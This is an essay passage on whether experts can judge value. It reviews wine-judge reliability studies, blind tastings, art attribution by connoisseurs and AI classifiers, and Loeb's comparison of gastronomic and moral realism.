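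Experience improves tasters' descriptions less than one might expect. Experienced tasters are often no better than other people at naming odours. Knowledge can even mislead them, since a taster who has learned that reds smell of dark fruit may imagine those smells in a white wine dyed red. Weil tested critics' descriptions by asking people to pick the odd glass out of three and then match a published description to the right wine. About half found the odd glass, and only about half of those matched the description correctly, which is no better than chance.

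This result is harder to explain away than his earlier ones. If half the tasters found the odd glass, about a quarter of all tasters noticed the difference and another quarter guessed correctly. If everyone who noticed the difference could also use the description, about three quarters of those who found the odd glass would have matched it correctly, even if the lucky guessers chose at random. A description that only other critics can apply may still be accurate, as a radiologist's report can be, but it gives Goldman's novice nothing to check.

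Other descriptions have done better. Smith points out that a practised taster can predict how a wine will change in the glass or over years in the bottle, or how it will taste a degree or two warmer. Anyone can check these predictions by tasting the wine later. Langford has noticed "again and again" how similar professionals' notes are when they taste a range of red Bordeaux blind. He thinks this is overwhelming evidence of real patterns in the taste of wine. He is probably right about the patterns, although he is reporting an impression from his working life rather than a count.

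### The same wine poured three times

Robert Hodgson taught oceanography and statistics at a university in California and owns a small winery there. According to Whitman College's *Retired professor, winemaker questions wine awards*, he began to wonder how wines such as his could win gold at one competition and do badly at others. The organisers of the California State Fair's wine competition agreed to let him test their judges. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports the results from 2005 to 2008, with between 65 and 70 judges a year. The judges worked in panels of four, and each panel received a flight of 30 wines with sets of three glasses from the same bottle hidden among them.

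About 10% of the judges kept all three glasses of a wine within the same medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine a bronze and a gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. Hodgson also analysed each panel's scores and found that only about half of the panels gave awards based solely on the quality of the wine. In the others, the awards also depended on which judge was scoring.

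Even the 10% figure may overstate how many judges are reliable. Hodgson found that the judges who were most consistent in one year were about average in other years, so some of them had probably just been lucky.

The result counts against the medals, because competitions do use long flights, and drinkers who see a gold sticker on a bottle are relying on judgments made under those conditions. It is weaker evidence about what the same judges could do with six wines and plenty of time. Thirty wines is a lot for anyone's palate, even with spitting, and a dry wine tastes sharper after a sweet one. The order of presentation affects moral judgments too.

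Hodgson also compared the results of 13 American competitions, covering more than 4,000 wines. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 47% won gold in at least one, and 84% of those gold medallists also won no award in another. Winning gold at one competition was almost no indication that a wine would win gold at another.

In a follow-up, *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, Hodgson (2009) proposed a pass mark for judges based on Cohen's weighted kappa. This statistic measures how well a judge's repeat verdicts match beyond what chance would produce, counting large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A judge whose verdicts always match scores 1, and one who does no better than chance scores 0.

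Allowing for luck can make a judge's consistency look much less impressive. Suppose a judge gives ten wines either a silver or a bronze, does it again later, and awards eight silvers each time. If she chose at random, her two rounds would still match on 68% of the wines on average (0.8 × 0.8 for the silvers, plus 0.2 × 0.2 for the bronzes). If they actually match on 80%, her kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

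Hodgson suggested that an expert should reach 0.7. By that standard, fewer than 30% of the judges would count as experts, both in his own study and in an earlier one by Gawel and Godden. The cut-off is a matter of choice, but the people who fell short of it were already working as wine judges.

### A ratio that needs no right answers

A judge who gives every wine 88 points is consistent, but her scores are useless because they don't distinguish one wine from another. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio accounts for this by dividing a judge's discrimination between wines by her inconsistency.

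Suppose judge A scores three wines twice each, giving the first 90 and 91, the second 85 and 84, and the third 95 and 94. Her averages are 90.5, 84.5 and 94.5, and her overall average is about 89.8. The numerator of the ratio is the between-wine mean square. To calculate it, we square the difference between each wine's average and the overall average, then add the three squares to get 50.7. We multiply this by two, because she scored each wine twice, and divide by two, the number of wines minus one, which gives 50.7 again.

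The denominator of the ratio is the within-wine mean square. Each of the six scores is half a point from its wine's average, so the squared distances add up to 1.5. The mean square is this sum divided by three, or 0.5, because each of the three wines has one score beyond the one needed for an average. The ratio is 50.7 / 0.5, or about 101.

Judge B gives the same wines 90 and 82, 86 and 93, and 88 and 91. His averages are close together and his repeat scores are far apart, so the ratio falls to 0.4. In a long test, a judge who scored at random would get about 1.

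| Judge | Wine 1 | Wine 2 | Wine 3 | Between-wine mean square | Within-wine mean square | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 91 | 85, 84 | 95, 94 | 50.7 | 0.5 | 101 |
| B | 90, 82 | 86, 93 | 88, 91 | 8.2 | 20.3 | 0.4 |
| Scores by colour alone | 89, 90 | 82, 82 | 96, 96 | 98.2 | 0.17 | 589 |

The last judge in the table scores the wines by colour without tasting them, giving the darkest the highest mark. Colour is easy to see and doesn't change between pourings, so she does almost six times as well as judge A.

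A wine judge could plausibly rely on colour. A UC Davis summary of research on wine assessors reports that 64% of them discriminated better among red wines than among whites, and the researchers thought that the assessors may have used the colour of the reds as a cue to quality. Colour is a reasonable cue, because intense colour tends to go with flavour and other qualities that people look for in a red. But some of the assessors' measured skill could then come from sight rather than taste. One could detect a judge's reliance on colour by serving the wines in black glasses, or by adding dye as Morrot and colleagues did, and seeing whether her scores change. Such tests only detect shortcuts that somebody has thought of. A judge who relies on sweetness, alcohol or the weight of the wine in the mouth would pass both.

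Reversing a judge's scores also leaves the ratio unchanged. If we subtract each of judge A's scores from 180, the wine she liked least gets her highest marks, but the ratio is still 101.

A judge's score depends on the wines in the test. Almost anyone can score well on a great Bordeaux, a decent supermarket red and a bottle of vinegar, but hardly anyone can on wines from three neighbouring vineyards in the same year. Comparing two judges makes sense only if they tasted the same wines.

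### Do judges agree with each other?

In *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, Ashton (2012) treats reliability (a judge's consistency with their own earlier judgments) and consensus (agreement between judges) as necessary conditions for expertise. He compared results from studies of experienced wine judges with results from six other fields, including medicine, clinical psychology and auditing. Wine judges did worse on both measures. Professionals in the other fields also disagree with their own earlier judgments fairly often, but wine judges do so more.

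A judge's consistency with herself limits how closely she can agree with other judges. If two judges' errors are independent, the correlation between their scores can't exceed the square root of the product of each judge's correlation with herself. So if each judge's repeat scores correlate at 0.5, the two judges can't be expected to correlate at more than 0.5 with each other, even if they have identical taste.

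*An Analysis of Wine Critic Consensus* compared the ratings that prominent American wine publications gave to 853 wines from Washington and California, and found a moderately high correlation between most pairs of publications. If two publications' scores correlate at 0.6, for example, and their errors are independent, then their correlations with their own repeat scores must average at least 0.6. The critics therefore seem more consistent than Hodgson's judges, perhaps because they taste under better conditions or are better at the job.

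Or perhaps critics agree because they share information that doesn't come from tasting the wine. Critics who can see the label all know the producer's reputation, for example. But the publications' agreement was unrelated to whether they taste blind, which counts against this explanation. It doesn't rule it out, because even a critic who tastes blind may know the region and vintage, and may have read what others wrote about both.

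A competition can also get more reliable results from unreliable judges by averaging their scores. Suppose the scores of any two judges correlate at only 0.3. The average of a panel of four would then correlate with the average of a similar panel at about 0.63, because the judges' separate errors partly cancel out. This is a reason to take Hume's joint verdict more seriously than any single critic's. But if all four judge wine by its colour, averaging will only make the panel more consistent in judging by colour.

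### What people like when they can't see the price

Goldstein and colleagues tested whether people enjoy expensive wines more than cheaper ones when they don't know the prices. Robin Goldstein, a food and wine critic, ran 17 double-blind tastings in the United States between April 2007 and February 2008. The 506 volunteers gave 6,175 ratings to 523 wines, which cost from $1.65 to $150 a bottle. Before talking to anyone else, each taster answered "Overall, how do you find the wine?" with bad, okay, good or great, which the researchers coded from 1 to 4. About 12% of the tasters had some training, such as a sommelier course.

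The researchers then fitted a line relating the rating to the logarithm of the price, with a slope of −0.048 for untrained tasters and +0.090 for trained tasters. If one wine costs ten times as much as another, the logarithm of its price is higher by 2.3, so its predicted rating is about 0.11 lower among untrained tasters and about 0.21 higher among trained tasters. On a 100-point scale, these differences are about four and seven points.

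The untrained tasters' mild preference for cheaper wine is statistically significant, and so is the difference between the two groups. The trained tasters' preference for expensive wine is less certain, as Goldstein and colleagues say, because a preference that large would appear about one time in ten even if there were no real effect.

All these effects are much smaller than the differences between people. Price and training together accounted for about half of one percent of the variation in ratings. When the researchers also allowed for some tasters being more generous than others, the figure rose to 18%.

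The sample also contains little fine wine. When the researchers left out the cheapest and most expensive tenths, the remaining wines cost between $6 and $15. The effects were stronger among these wines, so a few unusual bottles at either end of the price range didn't cause them. But a connoisseur could fairly object that most of the evidence compares cheap wines with slightly more expensive ones.

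Smith makes a similar complaint about another well-known test, in which the psychologist Richard Wiseman found that visitors to a science festival couldn't pick out the more expensive wine. The expensive red Bordeaux cost just over £15, which Smith clearly thinks made it a poor test. He adds that the question was ambiguous. A novice may assume that the expensive wine is the one she likes best, or that it is the austere one she dislikes. If some visitors assumed the first and others the second, the results would be mixed even if everyone could taste the difference.

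Goldstein and colleagues' trained tasters are more interesting for the argument from taste because, unlike the untrained tasters, they tended to prefer more expensive wines even when they couldn't see the price. Perhaps training helps people notice what makes expensive wine better. It could equally teach them to like the style that expensive wine happens to have. The researchers also raise the possibility that people who already have unusual palates are the ones who sign up for courses. We can't tell from their data which explanation is right, because nobody tested the same tasters before and after training.

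Price is a poor outside check because critics help to set it. Goldstein and colleagues cite evidence that Parker's ratings raise the price of Bordeaux. *Wine epistemology* (Origgi, 2006) reports a study of the Bordeaux market in which a better reputation added more than twenty times as much to the price as better current quality did. If critics' approval makes wines expensive, we should expect people who have learned from critics to prefer expensive wines.

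### Can a verdict on wine be objective?

Smith defends the objectivity of tasting by arguing that the taste of a wine is not simply a sensation in the drinker. If it were, a wine would taste however it seemed to taste, and no one could ever be wrong about it. But tasters do find out that they were wrong. A wine may seem closed at first and open up an hour later, and someone who knows the vineyard and the season can tell whether it is performing as it should. Some disagreements also come from differences in what people can smell, not in their opinions. Most people can't smell certain compounds, and Smith knows two food and wine scientists who can't smell TCA, which causes cork taint. If they disagree about a corked bottle with a colleague who can smell TCA, the colleague is clearly right.

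All this is convincing about how experts describe wine. Smith wants it to apply to their verdicts too, and says that connoisseurs have authority because "they are good at appreciating what is there". But "appreciating", like Hume's "delicacy", covers both noticing a wine's features and valuing them. A sceptic can accept that connoisseurs are good at noticing without accepting that they are good at valuing.

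The philosopher Curt Ducasse, whom Smith quotes as his main opponent, held that there is only my taste and your taste, and no authorities. Smith replies that taste can be educated, and that a mentor can help a beginner discover more complex and interesting wines. But Ducasse had already argued that when someone's taste changes, we call it development if it moves towards our own taste and perversion if it moves away. Everyone who has finished a wine course will therefore say that their taste developed, but so will everyone who has been through a cult, so we can't tell from graduates' testimony whether the course improved their taste or corrupted it.

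Smith's sharper argument against the experimenters is that a researcher who wants to show that people can't tell good wine from bad has to choose some of each, and so must already accept that there is a difference. This doesn't seem to follow, because Weil could use Parker's ratings to choose his vintages without believing the ratings, much as someone can test a horoscope without believing in astrology. But the argument does show that such tests can't establish that all wines are equally good. At most they show that a particular group of drinkers can't taste the difference that critics claim.

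Langford dislikes most sherry, but as a professional taster he could still say that a bottle was a good example of a fino. According to Langford, Cain Todd's book *The Philosophy of Wine* (2010) also separates liking from judging, finds structure behind the similarity of blind tasters' notes, and defends much of the language critics use to describe wine. Langford is less comfortable with that language and admits that he has no decisive reply to people who make fun of it.

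Langford holds that we always judge a wine as one of its kind. We judge a red Burgundy by what can be done with pinot noir under the region's rules, and asking whether Burgundy is better than Bordeaux is like asking whether classical music is better than jazz. Within a kind, a judge can give reasons, such as the balance of fruit and acidity in a Sauternes. This makes objectivity easier to defend but narrows the claim, as Windsor's separate worlds of taste also do.

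Even when judging the same kind of wine, experts can disagree about what that kind should taste like. In 2004 the critics Jancis Robinson and Robert Parker fell out publicly over the 2003 vintage of Château Pavie, a red Bordeaux. Robinson found it overripe and compared it to port, while Parker thought it was superb. Both had tasted Bordeaux for decades. A rule to judge the wine as a Bordeaux wouldn't settle the dispute, which was partly about whether a good Bordeaux may taste like that.

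Langford also considers an objection much like Bourdieu's, that experienced tasters have all absorbed the same prejudices, perhaps partly from people who sell wine. He concedes that Australians and the French have somewhat different palates, but rejects the objection because of the evidence for objective criteria, though much of that evidence is itself agreement between tasters. He accepts that a test of experienced tasters could in principle prove him wrong, but thinks this highly improbable because the Master of Wine exams are so rigorous. When Langford wrote this in 2012, Hodgson had already published a test in which most of the experienced judges failed to repeat their own verdicts. The exams mainly test identification and reasoning, so people could pass them and still award medals unreliably.

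Origgi is more relaxed about the influence of other people's opinions. She argues that beginners in any field have to start by working out whom to trust, and that wine classifications and famous critics give them a starting point from which they can learn to discriminate for themselves. This is a sensible account of learning and also applies to physics students, but they can eventually test what they were taught by experiment.

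Parker's career shows how hard it is to find the equivalent in wine. Origgi traces his fame to the 1982 Bordeaux vintage, which he praised when British experts thought it overripe and not worth buying to keep. The rest of the world eventually came round to his view. Part of his judgment was a prediction that the wine would last, which anyone could test by opening a bottle years later, and time arguably proved him right. He also judged that rich, ripe wine of this sort is good. The world's agreement is much weaker evidence for that, because by then many drinkers had learned what to like from Parker.

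## Connoisseurs who attribute paintings

When a connoisseur says that Raphael painted an unsigned Madonna, the claim is true or false regardless of how anyone feels about the picture. The same is true of a wine taster's guess at the grape, but that guess can be checked against the label. Evidence about who made a painting may turn up centuries later, when someone finds a letter in an archive or X-rays the panel, or it may never turn up. Because some attributions do get checked, we can find out which connoisseurs have been right and ask whether their record is a reason to trust them about which paintings are good.

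### Ears, hands and the trained eye

Giovanni Morelli (1816–91), an Italian politician and critic who had studied medicine and taught anatomy, wanted to make attribution scientific. According to Spector's *The Method of Morelli and Its Relation to Freudian Psychoanalysis*, he looked for the master's touch in minor details. A copyist takes the most care with what viewers look at, such as the face and the pose. Hardly anyone looks at an earlobe, so each painter draws it out of habit, and the copyist's habit differs from the master's. To test a doubtful picture, Morelli compared its ears and hands with those in pictures whose painter was known.

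Morelli's most famous success was attributing to Giorgione a sleeping Venus in Dresden that the gallery had listed as a copy after Titian. In 1525 the Venetian collector Marcantonio Michiel had described a Venus by Giorgione to which Titian added a Cupid, and X-rays of the Dresden picture later revealed a Cupid under repainting at her feet. Michiel's notes were already in print, so they may have helped Morelli, but the X-rays could have turned up evidence against his attribution and did not. Even so, some scholars now attribute the whole picture to Titian.

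Salt, in *Snow White meets Giovanni Morelli*, points out that it takes a fairly large number of works known to be by a painter to establish how that painter habitually draws ears. Someone also has to decide which works those are. If earlier connoisseurs decided by eye, a picture that matches the works they chose may only match their opinions. Hume's critics complained of much the same circularity. Contracts and payment records avoid it, but only for some pictures.

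D'Angelo reports in *Giovanni Morelli e l'estetica positivistica* that Bernard Berenson, an American who became the most influential connoisseur of the next generation, called Morelli "the founder of the Method". Berenson's essay "Rudiments of Connoisseurship", which Minardi (2015) dates to about 1894, was published in 1902. In it he still used ears and hands as evidence but ranked them below what he called the sense of quality. Minor painters repeat themselves, so their habits identify them, but great painters vary more. Berenson thought that the greater the artist, the more an attribution depends on whether the picture is good enough to be his.

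He seldom explained an attribution in print. *A Free Art History Course* goes through one exception, his 1907 argument that Masaccio painted a certain Virgin and Child. He compared the panel with the frescoes in the Brancacci Chapel in Florence, where the figures' ears sit just as low on the head. Nobody has contested the attribution since, although panel and fresco are different media and Filippino Lippi finished part of the chapel.

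Ideas Roadshow's *The Knowing Eye* complains that connoisseurs too often fall back on words such as "intuition" and "instinct". Connoisseurs can be reliable without being able to explain their judgments, just as we can recognize a friend by her walk without being able to say how. But then we can judge them only by their record, and Berenson's is hard to interpret because, from 1912, he had a secret contract with the dealer Joseph Duveen that gave him a share of the profits on paintings he authenticated.

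### A statue with false papers

One of the best-known disputes between connoisseurs and laboratory scientists was about a kouros, a marble statue of a standing nude youth of a kind that Greek sculptors made in the sixth century BC. A dealer offered it to the J. Paul Getty Museum in California in 1983. It was unusually well preserved, and it came with letters that placed it in a Swiss collection for decades.

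The Getty spent more than a year investigating the statue. The geologist Stanley Margolis found that the marble was dolomite, probably from the island of Thasos, with a thin crust of calcite. He believed such a crust took centuries to form and that no forger could make one. But several connoisseurs distrusted the statue on sight. The Italian art historian Federico Zeri thought the fingernails looked wrong, and Thomas Hoving, a former director of the Metropolitan Museum of Art, said the first word that came to him was "fresh". Other specialists admired it, and the Getty bought it in 1985.

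Then new evidence cast doubt on the statue's age. One of the letters, dated 1952, had a postcode that did not exist until 1972. Another, dated 1955, mentioned a bank account opened in 1963. In 1990 the museum learned of a torso, certainly a modern fake, that closely resembled the kouros. Another scientist produced a similar chemical change in dolomite in the laboratory, which weakened Margolis's argument. Specialists met in Athens in 1992 and could not agree. For years the museum's label gave the date as about 530 BC "or modern forgery", and in 2018 the Getty took the statue off display.

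The connoisseurs who distrusted the statue at first glance come out of this story better than Margolis does, but it is weaker evidence for their skill than people often suggest. The false letters show only that somebody lied about where the statue had been, and smugglers also forge papers for genuine antiquities. We also remember the connoisseurs' reaction because it seems to have been right. A fair record would include any genuine statues that made them wince.

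Laboratory tests are better at ruling an artist out than at ruling one in. *Vision of Zacharias in the Temple* carries the date 1633. Otis (2026) reports that its pigments match those in accepted works by Rembrandt, and that its panel came from a tree felled between 1625 and 1640. A tree felled in 1700 would have ruled Rembrandt out. But the actual results fit both Rembrandt and a pupil using paint and panels from the same studio, so somebody still has to judge whose brushwork it is.

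A century ago scholars credited Rembrandt with 711 works. The Rembrandt Research Project, a team of Dutch art historians formed in 1968, rejected so many that only 250 were left by 1989, but later restored about 90 of the rejected works. At least one generation of experts must have been wrong about hundreds of pictures.

### One Madonna, two systems

The de Brécy Tondo is a round painting of the Virgin and Child that the collector George Lester Winward bought in 1981. The figures closely resemble those in Raphael's *Sistine Madonna*, painted around 1513. Harris (2023) notes in *‘Clearly a copy from the 19th century’* that people had assumed the Tondo was a Victorian copy, though pigment tests had found materials that sixteenth-century painters used.

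In 2023 Hassan Ugail, a professor of visual computing at the University of Bradford, compared the faces in the two paintings using a neural network trained for facial recognition. According to Scientific American's *Mystery Portrait May Be a Raphael, Artificial Intelligence Suggests*, the network rated the Madonnas' faces 97% similar and the children's 86%. Ugail concluded that the same artist had very probably painted both. Art historians drew the opposite conclusion from the likeness. Cammy Brothers said that the Tondo was "not in any interesting way a variation" on the *Sistine Madonna*, which is what one would expect of a copy. Lisa Pon said that other artists copied Raphael even in his lifetime, and that a later copyist might have used old pigments to make the work look authentic.

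The art historians have the better argument here. Face-recognition software has to match two photographs of one person despite differences in lighting and angle, and a good copy of the *Sistine Madonna* shows the same face as the original. Suppose a second version by Raphael and a careful copy would each score above 95% nine times out of ten. A score of 97% would then not change the odds that Raphael painted the picture.

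Art Recognition, a Swiss company that sells authentication, ran its own analysis and found an 85% probability that Raphael did not paint the Tondo. According to Art Recognition's *Raphael*, the company's model considers brushstrokes, colour and the placement of objects. The company trained it on more than 100 images, including imitation Madonnas as examples of what Raphael did not paint.

The Bradford group also built a system of this second type. In *Deep transfer learning for visual analysis and attribution of paintings by Raphael*, Ugail, Stork and colleagues (2023) started with a network already trained to recognize everyday objects. They used it to turn each image into a list of numerical features, then trained a classifier to separate 49 paintings by Raphael from 49 by other artists, including Rembrandt and van Dyck. They also analysed the edges in each image, where brushwork often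 shows. The classifier was 98% accurate in testing. According to Artnet News, Ugail told the BBC that a new model had confirmed the Tondo as "most likely by Raphael".

The 98% is less impressive than it sounds. Rembrandt was born more than a century after Raphael, and telling the two apart is much easier than telling Raphael from an imitator, which is the task the Tondo poses. Ugail and colleagues acknowledge that the system's value depends on whose works make up the comparison set, and that visual analysis is only one part of authentication. Art Recognition used more suitable comparisons, though it has a commercial interest in its own method. The systems gave opposite results largely because they performed different tasks. Bradford's first system measured whether two faces matched, its second distinguished Raphaels from works by other well-known painters, and Art Recognition's distinguished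 them from imitations.

### What a score of 85% is worth

Art Recognition has since contradicted scholars about Caravaggio's *The Lute Player*, which exists in three versions. Holland (2026) reports in *Masterpiece or cheap copy?* that art historians broadly accept two of them and regard the third, from Badminton House in England, as a copy. The company's model gave the Badminton version an almost 86% chance of being authentic and classified one of the accepted versions as probably a copy. Carina Popovici, the company's chief executive, admits that it isn't always clear how the models reach their conclusions. The disagreement has not yet been resolved.

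The case of a disputed van Gogh portrait in Oslo is stronger evidence for the company's model. The model put the chance that the portrait was genuine at 97%, and according to Holland, researchers who studied the materials and the artist's letters later concluded that it was genuine. Their conclusion is the right sort of evidence because they did not rely on the model. But to judge the model's reliability, we would need to know about every verdict that someone later tested, including the wrong ones.

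Agreement between a model and a scholar is weaker evidence when the scholar helped choose the model's training data. Art Recognition's *Anthony van Dyck’s Portrait of Don Felipe de Guzmán* reports that an expert named Büttner concluded that van Dyck did not paint the portrait, and that the model "independently" reached the same conclusion, with a probability of 79%. Büttner had also approved the van Dycks on which the company trained the model. The agreement is still some evidence, because he didn't give the model his opinion of this portrait, but any mistaken idea he has of van Dyck's style could have reached the model through the training set.

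*Rembrandt through the eyes of the machine* (Arias–Rosales, Wheelock and colleagues, 2026) combines image analysis with expert guidance and reports 95.8% accuracy in cases where the system was highly confident. The researchers also tested a portrait from an attic in Maine, which had sold for $1.41 million in 2024 because bidders thought it might be a Rembrandt. It scored 84.7%. According to menow.fr's *Retrouvé dans un grenier, ce portrait vendu 1,41 million de dollars*, that score expresses the model's confidence in its classification and doesn't take account of the paint's chemistry or the picture's history. The system can show which areas influenced the result. If the hands look wrong, researchers can exclude them and see how the score changes, which gives a specialist something definite to examine.

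A system that is highly accurate on museum pictures can still be wrong about most of the attic finds it accepts as genuine. Suppose it correctly classifies 96% of Rembrandts and 96% of other portraits, and that 5 in every 1,000 portraits owners send in are by Rembrandt. Out of 1,000, it will accept about 5 real Rembrandts and about 40 others, so an accepted portrait has roughly a one in nine chance of being real. The same arithmetic applies to a human connoisseur.

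Sometimes there is no simple answer to who painted a picture. Art Recognition's model found no sign of Jan van Eyck's brushwork in either of two near-identical paintings of Saint Francis. The van Eyck scholar Till-Holger Borchert told reporters that this supported the theory that both came from van Eyck's workshop, though not necessarily from his own hand (*New Analysis Challenges Authenticity of Two Van Eyck Paintings*, Tomorrow's World Today).

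### From attribution to merit

Suppose a connoisseur has attributed forty unsigned pictures and documents later confirm thirty-six of the attributions. It makes sense to trust her about who painted the forty-first, even if no document ever turns up, because it poses the same kind of problem. It is less clear that we should trust her judgment that the forty-first is a finer painting than the one beside it.

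If Berenson is right that connoisseurs rely partly on a sense of quality to attribute paintings, each confirmed attribution is some evidence that the connoisseur has that sense. Brothers seems to rely on hers in judging the Tondo, since she takes its lack of invention as a sign that it is a copy. A good record also suggests that the connoisseur looks carefully, has compared many pictures, and doesn't let an owner's hopes affect her judgment. Hume wanted much the same traits in a true judge.

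Morelli's method and the image classifiers count against this. Morelli chose ears because painters put so little artistic effort into them, and Art Recognition's model can attribute a picture without assessing its merit. A good record of attributions can therefore come from a skill that has nothing to do with judging quality. Even if a connoisseur uses her sense of quality, a document can confirm only that she told Raphael's work from his pupils', not that Raphael's is better. Someone who found Raphael insipid could use the insipidness as a clue and be right just as often.

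People easily confuse authorship with merit, partly because the word "authentic" covers both. *Connoisseurship* distinguishes an authentic Raphael, which is a painting by Raphael, from a work praised as authentic because it is original or expressive. In 1937 the Dutch scholar Abraham Bredius announced the discovery of a Vermeer, *The Supper at Emmaus*, and was inclined to call it the painter's masterpiece. Han van Meegeren confessed in 1945 that he had painted it himself, and chemists found a modern synthetic resin in the paint. This refuted the attribution but not, strictly, the praise, since the picture looked the same as before. Yet few people admire it now. Either Vermeer's name made people overrate the picture or the scandal makes them underrate it. In both cases the judgment of quality followed the attribution, so a connoisseur who is usually right about who painted a picture may be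 basing her judgment of its quality on the painter's name.

We could ask connoisseurs to rank unfamiliar pictures by quality before anyone knows who painted them, then check later whether the masters' own works ranked above the workshop copies. If they did, we would know that connoisseurs can judge quality without knowing the painter's name. But this test assumes that the masters painted better than their assistants, which is easy to accept for Raphael only because we already trust someone's judgment of him.

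A record of correct attributions is good reason to trust a connoisseur about what is in a picture, such as which passages a weaker hand painted, and slight reason to trust their judgment of how good it is. The same seems true of moral advice. If a doctor usually predicts correctly which patients will come to regret an operation, we have reason to trust her about regret, and probably about which details of a case to look at. But her predictions could all be right while she was wrong about whether she may overrule a patient who will regret refusing an operation. Proposals to choose AI reasoners by their record on checkable questions rely on the same inference, from being right about one kind of question to being right about another.

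## Whether expertise needs facts: Loeb's food critic and McGrath's moral adviser

People who rely on the argument from taste hold that there can be experts on value, even though no document or laboratory test can show how good a picture is. Two philosophers have challenged this position in different ways. Don Loeb asked whether we have any more reason to believe in moral facts than in facts about good food. Sarah McGrath asked why, if there are moral facts, it seems so odd to take an expert's word for them.

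### Realism about food

*Gastronomic Realism* appeared in a journal issue that was partly a response to Daniel Robinson's *Praise and Blame*, a defence of moral realism. Loeb rejects moral realism. He defines gastronomic realism as the view that some foods are better than others whatever anyone believes, so it could be a fact that one Valpolicella is excellent and one vichyssoise is inferior. "Better" here means better as food, not healthier, cheaper or kinder to animals, so tofu may be healthier than a potato gratin and still be worse. Loeb expects most readers to find the view silly, but he argues that the standard defences of moral realism work about as well for gastronomic realism.

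Realists usually begin with what moral life is like. We wonder what morality demands of us, we state those demands in the same grammar as facts, and we think we could be wrong about them. We don't feel that we are making them up. Many realists conclude that we should accept their view unless someone refutes it.

Eating out is similar to moral experience. A diner may wonder whether she ordered the best dish on the menu, which is a different question from whether she will like it. She may say that the snails were magnificent, as if reporting a fact about them. Loeb thinks it quite normal to say that only a philistine would fail to see that good Vermont maple syrup is better than Log Cabin Lite. People also say that taste is subjective, but ethics teachers hear students say "It's all relative" about morality too. Loeb doubts that the feel of our experience supports realism about either subject,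 but a realist who relies on it in ethics has little reason to dismiss it when the subject is food.

The best-known objection to moral realism is that people disagree about morality, and that their views seem to come from their cultures. Loeb compares this with disagreement about food, using the example of caviar, which he claims to find exquisite and his son insists is awful. Realists have several ways to explain moral disagreement without giving up on moral facts, and Loeb applies each of them to disagreement about food.

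| How the realist explains a disagreement | In ethics | In food |
|---|---|---|
| Some goods can't be compared | Preserving a forest or preserving timber jobs | Cheese Doodles or Double Stuff Oreos |
| Two answers are equally good | Giving to Oxfam or to Unicef | Two kinds of dumpling on a dim sum menu |
| One side lacks experience | Learning to appreciate other people's rights takes time | A child prefers macaroni to tripe, which she has never tasted |
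| Irrelevant facts distort the judgment | Someone dwells on what an act will cost him | A boy loves haggis until he learns what is in it |
| Particular cases can correct a general view | We test a principle against our judgments of cases | "Fish is awful" gives way to salmon, sturgeon and pike |

Loeb notes that nobody had seriously surveyed the actual disagreements in either field to see how many of them such explanations cover. He doesn't discuss Hodgson's wine judges. A judge who gives the same wine a bronze and then a gold disagrees with herself, and her culture can't explain that. A realist could still say that the wine has a definite quality and that she is bad at measuring it. Her inconsistency is evidence against her expertise, but not against there being facts about the wine's quality.

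Another objection comes from Gilbert Harman, who argued, roughly, that we should believe in a kind of fact only if we need it to explain something. Nicholas Sturgeon replied with the case of Selim Woodworth, a midshipman who was expected to help rescue the Donner party, settlers trapped by snow in the mountains of California. Woodworth did very little, and Sturgeon quotes a historian's explanation that he was "just no damned good". Loeb similarly asks why Ben and Jerry's has never sold ketchup-and-onion ice cream. The answer is that it would be awful. A sceptic will say that people wouldn't like it, which explains the company's decision without any facts about value. But a realist about food can say that they wouldn't like it *because* it would be awful, just as Sturgeon can say that Woodworth's badness consisted in his laziness and selfishness. The only weakness of both replies, it seems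 to me, is that they add a word to an explanation that already works.

 Someone who knew only that people would hate the flavour, or that Woodworth was lazy and selfish, could have predicted the same events.

J. L. Mackie worried instead that moral facts would be strange, unlike anything else in the world, and that we would need a special faculty to detect them. Many realists now answer that goodness is a natural property, which we recognize with our ordinary senses and some background knowledge. In the same way, we can identify Shriners, members of an American fraternal order known for its red hats, without a special faculty. Loeb says that a realist about food can give the same answer, since an informed eater can tell a good hot dog from a bad one more easily than she can tell a good person from a bad one.

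### What Loeb concludes

If facts about good food are absurd, and moral facts have no better support, then moral facts seem absurd too. Loeb was tempted by this conclusion when he started the paper but ended up withholding judgment. The comparison shows only that we should accept or reject the two kinds of realism together, and he came to think there might be more to gastronomic realism than he had assumed. This is a problem for the argument from taste, which depends on it being fairly obvious that there are no independent facts about good wine. Hanson's comparison of moral facts with facts about beauty raises the same problem.

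Loeb instead concludes that the existence of such facts matters less than people think. Suppose gastronomic realism is true and he has become good at recognizing excellent food. He might improve his diet and come to enjoy much of that food. But some excellent foods would probably still taste awful to him however often he tried them, and hardly anyone would say he should keep eating them. He could ignore their excellence without being irrational, just as he could ignore the rules about which fork to use.

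Loeb thinks the same is true of morality. Even if there are moral facts, each of us has to decide whether to live by them, and morality can't make that decision for us because we are deciding whether to accept its authority. He imagines someone who accepts that his behaviour makes him a bad Kantian but sees no reason to be a Kantian. Realists often ask how anti-realists can take their own values seriously if those values are only things they happen to care about. Loeb answers that realists are in the same position, because they obey the moral facts only if they happen to care about them.

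Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, raises a similar problem. A person could know all the facts about what she ought to do and still have to settle whether to consult those facts. Clarke-Doane thinks that only noncognitivists who hold that asking what I ought to do just is asking what to do avoid this problem. For them, settling that question ends in an intention, so nothing is left to decide.

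Loeb's argument may prove too much, though. Someone could say that he sees which way the evidence points but hasn't decided whether to let evidence govern his beliefs, and we wouldn't conclude that ignoring evidence is sensible. A person can ask why he should care about any standard, but whether that is a good question depends on the standard. It is a good question about caviar because only his own dinner is at stake.

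### Demands that apply whatever you want

This suggests the main reply to Loeb, which he mentions in a footnote. Moral demands seem to be categorical, meaning that they apply to people regardless of what they want, while culinary demands are not. Someone who hates oysters has no reason to order them, however good they are, but someone who hates keeping promises still has a reason to keep them.

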